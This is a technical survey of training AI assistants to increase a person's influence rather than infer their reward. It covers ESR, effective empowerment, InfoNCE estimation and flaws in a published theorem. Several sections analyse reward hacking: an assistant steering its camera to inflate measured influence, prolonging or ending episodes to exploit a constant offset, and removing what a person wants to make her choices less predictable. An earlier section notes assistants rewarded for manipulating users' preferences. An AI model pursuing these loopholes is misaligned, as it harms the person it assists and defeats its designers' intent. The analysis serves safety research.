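# Training assistants to increase a person's influence without inferring their reward, from gridworlds to coding assistants

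## Helping a person without inferring what they want

An AI assistant is a program that acts alongside a person to make their task easier. It might control a robot that clears a path, play as a partner in a cooking game, or complete lines of code. Often only the person knows what the task is. In most research on this problem, the assistant estimates the person's goal from their behaviour and then works towards that estimate. A smaller line of work trains the assistant to increase how much the person's actions affect what happens later, without using the person's goal in training.

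### The usual answer: estimate the reward

A *state* is everything that matters about the environment at one moment, such as the positions of people and objects, or the text of a program so far. An *action* is what the person or the assistant does next. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ, that only the person can see. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and updates it by watching what the person does. Because they share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to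 learn, though no rule requires either.

The robot's side of the game is reward inference. It estimates what a person wants from their behaviour, as a numerical reward, and then optimises that estimate. The classic form is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell defined in 2000 as finding the reward function that an observed actor is optimising. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they valued the reward partly because it describes behaviour more compactly than a list of actions does. The reward also carries over to new places. A robot that has inferred that a person wants coffee can make a new plan in an unfamiliar kitchen, where copying the person's movements from another kitchen would fail.

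An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows the inference at work, and how it can mislead. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so that she barely cares. Acting for herself alone she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that began with no lean either way, and that takes her choice as the best available, can conclude only that θ is above 0.5. Its average guess is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. She would have done better to give up 0.04 and make one of each, provided the robot took that as a sign of near-indifference. (The figures for θ = 0.52 are this report's own arithmetic.)

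### Where the estimate goes wrong

An assistant that infers a person's reward from their behaviour needs a model of how people act given what they want. The common choice is noisy rationality, which assumes that people take better actions with higher probability. Real people are short-sighted, overconfident and clumsy with unfamiliar controls, so the model is always somewhat wrong, and how much harm this does depends on how the model is wrong.

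Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In any task with continuous actions, they could construct a person for whom the squared error in the reward exceeds half the largest possible, however small the allowed gap between the assumed and the true behaviour. The construction biases the person on exactly the actions the robot observes, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error grows at most in proportion to the error in the behaviour model, so better models of people lead to better inferred rewards. The condition is roughly that raising the reward of something a person already prefers never turns the person away from it.

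Being wrong about the kind of irrationality seems to matter most. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), a wrong assumption about the kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a person who sees only a few steps ahead may take a small nearby reward over a large distant one. A robot that assumes the person plans far ahead concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. An error about the options open to the person can be worse still. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the robot takes the person's feedback for the worst possible choice and learns the opposite of the true reward.

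Observing a person for longer does not always reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how well the person plans. For example, a person who walks into the left-hand room could equally be a competent planner who wants to be there or a hopeless one who wanted the right-hand room. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which is true, so someone has to add an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

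People's preferences also change, and an assistant can influence them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks for fast food. The assistant must then decide which instruction to follow. If training rewards Alice's future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may score better than encouraging her to eat well. They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count, including using those of the earlier self or the later self. Every one either rewarded influence that people may not want or was so cautious that, in many settings, doing nothing became the only optimal behaviour.

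In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) doubt that a person's preferences can always be modelled as a consistent numerical reward. Even when they can, there may be too many candidate goals to search, or the goals may be too vague to write down.

Reward inference can still work, and recent research has advanced it considerably. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10^400 possible goals; earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. A simulated builder working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks per house and finished 71% of it. With the assistant, the builder placed or broke about 158 blocks, and together they finished 80%. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. But the method needs a model that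 predicts how people build and a supply of example houses to learn from. Planning under uncertainty about the goal was also so hard that a standard learning algorithm produced an assistant that didn't help at all. The alternative tries to avoid these requirements.

### Raising a person's influence instead

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an assistant increase a person's ability to control the environment, whatever the person means to do with it. Myers and colleagues took up the idea with a different measure of control. Their approach requires that some of the actions in the environment be identifiably the person's, but it doesn't require a theory of why people act as they do. The problem is still formally an assistance game, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes influence as a proxy for the reward that the assistant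 cannot see. The working assumption is that people with more influence will mostly get more of what they want.

To train on influence, one has to measure it, and the measure in this literature is mutual information: how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities X and Y,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X (its *entropy*) and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left over once Y is known. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit of uncertainty; a reliable report of the result removes all of it, so the report and the toss share 1 bit. A report that someone made up without looking shares 0.

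Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used this in 2005 to define *empowerment*. In the notation of Ellis and colleagues, the empowerment of an agent in state $s_t$ is

$$\max_{p(a_t^n \mid s_t)} I(a_t^n;\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t),$$

where $a_t^n$ is a sequence of n actions and $s_{t+n}$ the state that follows them. The maximum runs over every possible way of choosing the actions. Engineers call such a maximum a channel capacity, the most information that a line can carry, and here the line runs from what an agent does to what the world looks like afterwards. If actions change nothing, empowerment is 0 bits. If they can reliably bring about any one of N different outcomes, it is log₂ N bits. The quantity concerns potential only: as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out, the way of acting that attains the maximum need not be the way the agent acts.

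Myers and colleagues dropped the maximum. Their *effective empowerment* is the mutual information between actions and later states under the way the person actually behaves. For one moment t it is

$$I(a_t^H;\, s^+ \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s_{t+K} \mid s_t, a_t^H)}{P(s_{t+K} \mid s_t)}\right].$$

Here $a_t^H$ is the person's action and $s^+$ is a state K steps later, with K drawn at random. The top of the fraction is the probability of that later state given the action; the bottom is its probability averaged over everything the person might have done in that situation. If the action makes no difference, the two are equal and the logarithm is 0. The full objective adds up these terms over time:

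$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the person and the assistant. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*, which makes later moments count for less. At γ = 0.9 a moment ten steps away has about a third of the weight of the present one. The same γ sets how far ahead $s^+$ tends to lie, about ten steps on average at 0.9. Because of the sum, an assistant can gain by acting now so that the person's choices matter later.

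The practical reason for dropping the maximum is that a training run only provides samples of what the person did, not of what a person who maximized their influence would have done.

### Two doors

A person chooses between a left door and a right door with equal probability. Each door leads to a different room. Before she chooses, an onlooker has 1 bit of uncertainty about which room she will enter, and seeing her choice removes it. In the formula, the room she enters has probability 1 given her action and ½ on average, so her effective empowerment is log₂ (1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. Her empowerment is also 1 bit, because no other way of choosing between two outcomes gives a higher value.

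If both doors instead open onto the same corridor, she ends up there whatever she does. Both probabilities are then 1, and both measures fall to 0 bits. An assistant that restores the second room raises each measure from 0 to 1 bit.

The measures differ when the person has a habit. If both rooms are open but she always goes left, the onlooker learns nothing new from her action, and her effective empowerment is 0 bits. Her empowerment is still 1 bit, because she could choose each room equally often. If she goes left nine times in ten, her effective empowerment is about 0.47 bits.

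That zero could be a problem, because people who know what they want are often predictable. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that, once the goal is fixed, a person who pursues it without any randomness generates no information of this kind. But if half of the people at the fork always want the left room and half always want the right one, their pooled behaviour carries 1 bit again. An assistant that trains with a variety of people, or with one person who has a variety of goals, therefore has a nonzero quantity to measure.

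There is a case for measuring actual behaviour despite the zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a person one of four goals and three moves, and compare two assistants. With the first, she can flip any of seven switches that have no bearing on any goal, but she can't reach any goal. Her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the second, the switches do nothing but she can reach every goal, and her empowerment is about 3.7 bits. Maximising empowerment therefore selects the first assistant. Measuring the information that her actions generate while she pursues her goal favours the second, with 2 bits against 0 for the first, as long as she leaves the switches alone.

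Neither measure depends on whether people end up where they meant to go, though. If the two rooms behind the doors are swapped, a person who chooses by the old layout lands in the wrong room every time, yet effective empowerment stays at 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise prove that shuffling which goal leads to which outcome doesn't change the information between a person's goal and the path that follows, even when every chance of success drops to zero. People would presumably notice the swap and adapt, but the objective itself doesn't penalise it.

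### What "reward-free" means here

The experiments still include a true reward, because a simulated person needs something to pursue and researchers need a way to tell whether the assistant helped. In the work that follows, researchers use this reward to evaluate the assistant but not to train it. ESR, the method of Myers and colleagues, trains the assistant on an estimate of the person's influence, and the researchers then report how much reward the person collected. The method does assume that the assistant can observe the person's actions and that both share the same view of the state.

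ESR learns that estimate by telling true pairs of actions and futures from mismatched ones. A theorem by Myers and colleagues connects effective empowerment to the reward a person can expect, under strong assumptions about what people might want. Tests in a gridworld (a small board of squares) and a cooking game compare ESR with AvE and with reward inference. Other gridworld tests add a bystander, whom the assistant is not trying to help, and measure how that person's influence changes. EELMA, an estimator from 2025, applies effective empowerment to language-model agents, whose states and actions are text. Ellis and colleagues' method, Empower, trains a coding assistant to complete only text that is predictable to a language model. They tested it with a simulated programmer and then with 18 human programmers.

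## How ESR learns how far a person's actions shape the future

Measuring effective empowerment requires two probabilities for each future state, one given the person's action and one averaged over her possible actions. In a small gridworld, a program could estimate both by counting how often each future follows each action. In a cooking game that the assistant sees as images, the same state may rarely occur twice, so counting doesn't work. Older methods simulate many possible futures and measure how widely they spread, or learn a model that predicts the next state. According to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, neither scales to complex environments. ESR (Empowerment via Successor Representations) instead trains neural networks to match each situation with the future that followed it, then uses the networks' scores to compute the ratio of the two probabilities.

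### Picking a future state

Training starts from records of the person and the assistant acting together. Each record lists the state, the person's action and the assistant's action at every step. For a moment t in a record, ESR picks one later state from the same record, K steps ahead. K is random and follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(K = k) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

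Choosing a future state this way is like walking forward through the record and stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the chosen state is one step ahead 10% of the time, two steps ahead 9% of the time and three steps ahead 8.1% of the time. Just over half of the chosen states lie within seven steps, and about one in twenty lies 30 or more steps ahead. An action whose effects appear only after 30 steps therefore adds little to the measured influence.

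### Three representations and two scores

A *representation* here is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from its input. ESR learns three of them, each with 100 numbers:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ depends on the current state s, the assistant's action $a^R$ and the person's action $a^H$.
- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ leaves out the person's action.
- $\psi(g)$ depends only on a future state g.

The networks receive the state as a stack of image layers, with one extra layer for each possible action. The layer for the action taken is filled with ones, and the other action layers are filled with zeros.

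ESR scores how well a present fits a future by taking the inner product of their representations, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The *action score*, $\phi^\top\psi$, measures this fit when the person's action is known, and the *baseline score*, $\phi'^\top\psi$, when it is unknown.

### Matching presents with futures

The networks learn these scores with InfoNCE, a training objective that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. The original task is to pick one true sample out of a set in which all the others are mismatched. ESR uses a symmetrised version. It takes a batch of N presents, each with the future that followed it. Writing $x_i$ for the representation of present i and $y_i$ for that of its future, the objective is

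$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log \frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_i^\top y_j}} + \log \frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_j^\top y_i}}\right].$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true future of present i, out of all N futures in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it gives to the true present for future i, out of all N presents. In a batch of four pairs, if all scores are equal, each fraction is ¼, the same as guessing. If the true future scores 2 and the other three score 0, the left-hand fraction is e² ÷ (e² + 3), or 0.71.

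Myers and colleagues call this a loss, but training maximises it because a larger value means better matching. They compute it separately for the action score and the baseline score, which both use the same ψ, and add the two results.

### What the scores converge to

A future that is common everywhere is poor evidence for any particular present, because it often turns up among the mismatched futures too. What helps with matching is how much likelier a future is after this present than it is in general. With perfectly trained networks, the scores become the logarithms of exactly that ratio, up to a constant:

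$$\phi(s,a^R,a^H)^\top\psi(g) = \log \frac{P(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{C_1\,P(g)}, \qquad \phi'(s,a^R)^\top\psi(g) = \log \frac{P(g \mid s, a^R)}{C_2\,P(g)}.$$

Here P(g) is how common g is among all the futures in the training data. C₁ and C₂ are unknown constants, which appear because matching depends only on differences between scores. For example, adding 5 to every score that involves one particular present multiplies the top and bottom of the left-hand fraction by the same number, so the fraction doesn't change. When the task is only to pick a future for a given present, the best score is therefore the log ratio plus any function of the present, as *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) states. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give the corresponding result for picking a present for a given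 future, where the added term can be any function of the future.

ESR's objective contains both tasks. A leftover that varied from present to present would distort the comparison between presents, and the same holds for futures, so any leftover must be the same for every pair of present and future.

The leftover ends up in the assistant's reward, so if it varied with the state, the assistant could get more reward by steering towards states with a large leftover, without giving the person any more influence.

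### From two scores to a reward

The assistant's reward is the action score minus the baseline score:

$$r = \big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H) - \phi'(s,a^R)\big)^\top \psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g \mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(g \mid s,a^R)} + \log\frac{C_2}{C_1}.$$

P(g) appears in both scores and cancels, leaving a measure of how much the person's action changed the probability of the future that followed, plus a constant. Averaged over many futures, the logarithm of the ratio is the mutual information between the person's action and the future state.

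Suppose a person is equally likely to go left or right, and each action has a 0.9 probability of taking her to the side she chose. Suppose also that each side makes up a tenth of all futures in the training data and both constants are 1. If she goes left, the scores in nats are as follows.

| Where she ends up | Probability after going left | Average probability | Action score | Baseline score | Reward |
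|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.197 | 1.609 | 0.588 |
| Right side | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.609 | −1.609 |

The reward is positive when the future is one that her action made likelier, and negative when it is one that her action made less likely. On average it is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits. Going right gives the same average. If her actions worked every time, the value would be 0.693 nats, which is 1 bit. If an obstacle makes both actions end alike, the two probabilities are equal for every future and the reward is 0. An assistant that moves the obstacle away therefore gains 0.368 nats at that moment. (The example is this report's own arithmetic.)

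Myers and colleagues also describe the measure geometrically. Each action leads to its own distribution over future states, which can be drawn as a point, and an action has more influence the further its point lies from the average of all the points. Mutual information is the average of these distances, weighted by how often the person takes each action. Myers and colleagues instead equate it with the largest distance. The two are equal when the person's habits happen to maximise the information, as when she picks each of two working doors half the time. For someone who goes left through working doors nine times in ten, the distance is 0.15 bits for going left and 3.32 bits for going right (this report's calculation), and the weighted average is the 0.47 bits found earlier. The error doesn't affect the algorithm, which averages over the actions that the person takes.

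### The training loop

At the start, the assistant's policy and the three representations are random, and a store of past experience, the *replay buffer*, is empty. Training then repeats three steps until the policy stops improving:

1. The person and the assistant act together for a while, and the program adds the record to the replay buffer.
2. The program updates the representations on the recorded presents and futures, using the matching objective.
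3. The program updates the assistant's policy by reinforcement learning, with the difference between the two scores as the reward.

For the last step, Myers and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of long-term reward. It also gives the policy a bonus for staying somewhat random, which helps it explore. The long-term estimate lets the assistant act now to increase the person's influence later.

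The loop has to alternate because it estimates how likely a future is, which depends partly on what the assistant will do. Every change to the assistant's policy therefore makes the representations slightly out of date. The person may change too, and Myers and colleagues say they also studied a person who learns alongside the assistant. A single run took about 5 to 10 hours on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

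### The link to successor representations

The method's name refers to an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993. A *value function* predicts how much reward will follow from a state, with later rewards counting for less. A *successor representation* predicts how often each state will follow instead, with later visits counting for less:

$$M(s, g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1}\,\mathbf{1}[s_{t+k} = g] \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right].$$

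The symbol **1** equals 1 when the person and the assistant are in state g at that step, and 0 otherwise. If γ = 0.9 and they enter g on the next step and stay there forever, M is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 1, the probability that a randomly chosen future state is g. In general, (1 − γ)M(s, g) is the probability that ESR's sampling picks g.

Successor representations are useful because they separate what will happen from how good it is. Once M is known, one can find the value of a state under any reward by multiplying each entry of M by the reward in the corresponding state and adding up the results. ESR learns the logarithm of the ratio of M to how common the state g is overall. It then rewards the assistant for the difference between the successor representation that follows the person's action and the one that averages over her possible actions, without using the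 person's reward.

Such a quantity can also be learned without classification. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) notes that earlier methods relied on contrastive samples, temporal-difference learning, or both. Temporal-difference learning builds the prediction for one state from the prediction for the next. The paper proposes an objective that needs neither and proves that this objective approximates the successor representation when the number of states is finite.

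### Variants that worked less well

Myers and colleagues tried three changes to the method. The first removes the assistant's action from the representations. The definition of effective empowerment doesn't require the action, but the gridworld assistant learned significantly better when it was included, and the gap was largest on the harder boards with more obstacles. They suggest that including the action makes the estimate less noisy and true futures easier to recognise.

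Including the action also changes what the method measures, which a version of the two doors makes clear. Suppose that just as the person picks a door, the assistant decides at random whether to swap the rooms behind them. She then has an even chance of ending up in either room, whichever door she picks. Without the assistant's action, her measured influence is 0 bits. With it, the measure is 1 bit, because anyone who knows whether the assistant made the swap can tell from her choice which room she will enter. As long as the two choose independently at each moment, including the assistant's action can only raise the true value of the measure. ESR therefore doesn't fully penalise an assistant for being unpredictable, although unpredictability takes control away from the person. (This argument is this report's own. It applies only to the assistant's current action, since ESR still averages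 over its later ones.)

Another variant uses a greedy assistant, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward at every step and ignores all later rewards. This corresponds to a discount factor of 0 in the reinforcement learning. The standard version uses 0.9 and did far better. Even the greedy assistant's reward depends on a future state, so it can reflect delayed effects of the person's current action. But the greedy assistant can't prepare for later rewards. If freeing a trapped person takes three moves and the first two change nothing for her, it has no reason to start.

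The last variant simplifies the reward. In the standard version, the reward depends on which future state the sampling happens to pick, which adds noise. In the example above it was 0.588 nine times in ten and −1.609 otherwise. Myers and colleagues show that one can calculate the average in advance by assuming that the representations of future states follow a standard bell curve in every direction. The sampled ψ(g) then drops out, and the reward becomes

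$$C_1\,e^{\frac{1}{2}\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,(\phi - \phi')^\top \phi,$$

where ‖φ‖ is the length of the vector φ. They expected this to help when the sampled reward is very noisy or the horizon is long, but in practice, it was less effective, and they attribute this to the extra structure that the assumption demands.

That demand is quite strong. The probabilities of all possible futures must add up to 1, and under the bell-curve assumption this forces the factor in front of the bracket to equal 1 for every state and action. All the vectors φ must then have the same length. If a trained network produces vectors of different lengths, the exponential magnifies the error. For example, raising ‖φ‖² from 4 to 8 multiplies the factor by 7.4. This may explain part of the poor result, but the consistency check is this report's own, and Myers and colleagues don't test it.

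### What the assistant needs in order to learn

ESR needs a record of the person's actions. In a video game, these are button presses, which are easy to record. In a real kitchen, a camera records continuous movement, which must then be divided into separate actions. Myers and colleagues name this as one of the main limitations and leave recognizing actions automatically to future work.

The assistant also learns by trial and error with the person present. Myers and colleagues' training curves run to about 250,000 steps with two obstacles and 1.5 million with ten. If each step is one moment of play, a real person taking one action per second would need more than 17 days without a break to complete 1.5 million steps. For much of that time, the assistant would not yet have learned to help. Using a simulated person makes this much training practical. Myers and colleagues hope to reduce the number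 of trials with methods that learn from existing data.

ESR also assumes that the person and the assistant have the same view of the state. It measures the person's influence over what the assistant can observe, so an assistant that can control its own observations may be able to raise the measure without helping. For instance, a household robot would record a high level of influence if it kept its camera on the one drawer the person was opening and closing. Myers and colleagues warn of this kind of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers intended.

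### The ceiling on InfoNCE

Besides training the scores, InfoNCE can be used to estimate mutual information. The estimate is the average log probability of the correct match plus log N, where N is the number of pairs in a batch. Poole and colleagues proved that, on average, this estimate never exceeds the true mutual information. It also can't exceed log N, because the logarithm of a probability is at most 0. With 64 pairs in a batch, the estimate is at most 6 bits, even if the true value is 20 bits.

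The estimate is too low even when the true value doesn't exceed the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) derived a tighter limit in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. A batch of 4 has a ceiling of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, but when the true value is 2 bits, the estimate is at most 1.19 bits. With a batch of 64, it is at most 1.93 bits. No finite batch eliminates the gap, and Ryu and colleagues conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information.

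The ceiling matters less for ESR than it first appears to, because the assistant's reward is the difference between two learned scores and doesn't involve the value of the objective. Poole and colleagues point out that the best possible scores don't depend on the batch size, so one can learn them from small batches. The quantity of interest is also small, since a single choice among six actions can carry at most log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6.

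In practice, both scores can be large even when the difference between them is small, so a small error in either can distort the reward. In a big environment, knowing where the person is now makes a nearby future thousands of times likelier than average, whatever she does next. The action score might then be 8.0 nats and the baseline score 7.4. The reward would be 0.6, and a 5% error in the action score alone would change it by 0.4. Matching also becomes easy in such cases, so training corrects the scores little further. The trained assistants' performance is better evidence than this example of how accurate the scores are in practice.

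Ryu and colleagues cite a 2020 result by McAllester and Stratos about estimating mutual information from N samples. If a method makes no assumptions about the data and guarantees with high probability that its estimate is not too high, that estimate can't exceed about log N. ESR avoids this limit because it plugs learned scores into the definition of mutual information, which gives no such guarantee. Its estimate can therefore be too high, and reinforcement learning tends to find whatever raises the reward, including errors in the estimate.

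### When a constant offset matters

The estimated mutual information is the true value plus log(C₂/C₁), an offset that the matching objective doesn't determine, so the size of the estimate is hard to interpret. Myers and colleagues report that in the gridworld the estimate quickly became positive during training and stayed positive, but the offset alone could make it positive. A rise over time is better evidence, provided that the offset isn't drifting.

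Ryu and colleagues propose removing the constant by adding an *anchor*, an extra option for when none of the candidates is the true match. To judge whether any candidate fits, the model needs scores that are meaningful on their own, not just relative to each other. On test data with known mutual information between 2 and 10 bits, and with batches of 64, this version followed the true values more closely than the other estimators they tried. The anchor did not improve the learned image representations. Accuracy on a standard image-recognition test was 65.7% with it and 66.0% without.

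ESR has no anchor. Myers and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because an offset doesn't change which policy is best. Their objective is an infinite sum. If every step adds an offset c, the total rises by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c = \frac{c}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 10c at γ = 0.9, whatever the assistant does.

The argument fails if an episode can end early, for example when the person reaches her goal. An episode of T steps collects only c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) from the offset, and the assistant can influence T. Suppose c is 0.1 nats and γ is 0.9. An episode of 10 steps collects 0.65 nats from the offset, and one of 50 steps collects 0.99. The assistant gains 0.34 nats by dragging the episode out, nearly as much as it gained in the earlier example from clearing an obstacle. A negative offset would instead reward it for bringing the episode to an end. (These figures are this report's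 own.)

Even without the offset, an assistant can lose reward when the person finishes her task, because mutual information is never negative and each extra step in which she has some influence adds to the total. Fixed-length episodes make the offset harmless again, but they remove the incentive to delay her only if she can keep acting after she reaches the goal, since a state in which nothing more can happen gives her no influence.

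## When more influence brings a person more reward

ESR trains an assistant to increase a person's influence over the future, but more influence doesn't necessarily bring her more of what she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents a theorem that a person with a given amount of influence collects at least a certain amount of reward on average. This is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward, as far as Myers and colleagues know. However, the printed proof has a gap, and the theorem covers fewer situations than it seems to.

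### The theorem and its assumptions

For a discount factor γ close enough to 1, the theorem is

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}_\gamma.$$

The left side is the square root of effective empowerment, measured in nats and summed over all moments. On the right, $\mathcal{J}_\gamma$ is the discounted total reward the person collects, averaged over the goals she might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number e is about 2.718, and β measures how strongly she prefers better actions.

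The theorem assumes that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*. If Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect after taking action a in state s, she chooses a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Suppose she has two actions, with Q-values of 1 and 0. She picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 88% at β = 2. Reward inference relies on this same model of noisy rationality. The argument that ESR's training helps people also depends on it, although the training itself does not.

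The theorem also assumes *skill coverage*, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed total of reward among the states is equally likely. On average, then, no state is more desirable than any other. In a kitchen, people would be as likely to want burnt soup as good soup. Myers and colleagues note that the argument also works for other distributions of goals if one adds a correction that favours the states people want more often. But calculating that correction requires knowing what people tend to want, and ESR is meant to work without that knowledge.

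The published formula for skill coverage contains an error. It sets the reward in each state to (1 − γ) times its share of the total, minus 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. Myers and colleagues say this has a mean of zero, but the mean is −γ/|S|. With ten states and γ = 0.9, a person's total reward would average −0.9, but the proof needs it to be between 0 and 1. The calculations below leave out the subtraction, which fixes the problem.

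The remaining assumptions are that every state is reachable and that the horizon is very long.

### A floor on reward

Rearranging the theorem shows that average reward is at least (e/β) times the square root of influence. If a person's influence is 0.1 nats, this lower bound is 0.43 for β = 2 and 0.086 for β = 10. The bound is weaker for a person who chooses more sharply (higher β), because her actions vary more with her goals and so carry more information for the same reward.

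A higher floor doesn't guarantee a higher reward. At β = 2, raising a person's influence from 0.1 to 0.4 nats raises the floor on her reward from 0.43 to 0.86, but her reward could still fall from 0.95 to 0.87 without violating the theorem.

An assistant can increase a person's influence by removing something she wants. Suppose she chooses once between two rooms, and the left one has coffee, which gives her a reward of 1. With β = 5, she goes left 99.3% of the time. Because she is predictable, her influence is only 0.04 nats. If the assistant removes the coffee, she has no reason to prefer either room, so she picks each half the time. Her influence rises to 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options, but her reward drops from 0.993 to 0.

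Training with people who have different goals weakens this incentive. Suppose half of the people want the coffee on the left and half want tea on the right. Their pooled choices are even, so influence is already 0.69 nats, and removing only the coffee lowers it to 0.57. But if the assistant removes both drinks, everyone picks at random and influence is 0.69 nats again. The assistant gains nothing by removing them, but it also loses nothing. (These examples are this report's own arithmetic.)

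The floor also applies only to the person the assistant is helping. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that the same help can reduce a bystander's influence.

### The gap in the proof

The proof starts by replacing the future with the goal. Lemma B.1 states that, over a very long horizon, a person's actions carry no more information about the future than they do about her goal. Lemma B.2 then limits how predictable a Boltzmann-rational person can be. If she has k options, each worth between 0 and 1, the entropy of her choice is at least

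$$\log k - \left(\frac{\beta}{e}\right)^2.$$

Entropy can't exceed log k, so knowing her goal can reduce the uncertainty about her choice by at most (β/e)². This limit doesn't yet involve the reward she collects.

Lemma B.3 brings in reward by multiplying (β/e)² by the square of the person's average *advantage*, which is how much more her actions are worth than random ones. The advantage is usually well below 1, so the new limit is much lower than the one Lemma B.2 supports. The proof cites only Lemma B.2 and the fact that no value exceeds 1, and neither justifies the extra factor.

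A small example shows that the step can fail. Half the people in a group want the left room and half want the right one. The room a person wants is worth 1 to them and the other is worth 0. With β = 1, each person picks the room they want 73.1% of the time.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Information that a choice carries about the goal | 0.111 nats |
| Limit from Lemma B.2, (1/e)² | 0.135 nats |
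| Average advantage over random choice, 0.731 − 0.5 | 0.231 |
| Limit after multiplying by the squared advantage | 0.007 nats |

The true information is about 15 times the claimed limit. The proof then replaces the advantage with the full average value, 0.731, which gives a looser limit of 0.072 nats that is still too low.

This report's own check shows that the printed argument fails to prove the theorem. Without the unsupported factor, the argument establishes only that influence can't exceed (β/e)², which gives no lower bound on reward. The check doesn't refute the theorem itself, because it uses two goals instead of the full range and a single choice instead of a long horizon.

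A smaller error concerns the entropy of action sequences. A person who takes three actions with six options each has 6³ = 216 possible sequences, so the entropy can be as high as log 216, or 5.4 nats. The proof instead uses log(3 × 6) = log 18, or 2.9 nats.

Myers and colleagues don't appear to have corrected the proof. The third version of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, from 16 January 2025, contains both errors, and the paper's public record listed no later version as of February 2026. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) restates the theorem for language-model agents and cites Lemma B.3 for the proof.

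Song and colleagues also define reward differently, adding a bonus for unpredictable behaviour at every step. With six actions, β = 2 and γ = 0.99, an agent that acts at random would collect a total bonus of about 90, while its reward could be at most 1 (this report's calculation). A lower bound on the sum of the two therefore guarantees almost nothing about the reward.

### A bound that does hold for one choice

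For a single choice, a weaker version of Lemma B.3 is easy to prove:

$$I(R; a) \;\le\; \beta \times \text{advantage},$$

where I(R; a) is the information that the person's action a carries about her goal R. The reason is that a Boltzmann-rational person's log probability for each action is β times its value, plus a constant. It follows that β times her advantage equals the distance from her behaviour to random behaviour plus the distance back, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaged over goals, the first of these distances is at least as large as the information, and the second is never negative. In the example above, the bound is 0.231 nats, safely above the true 0.111.

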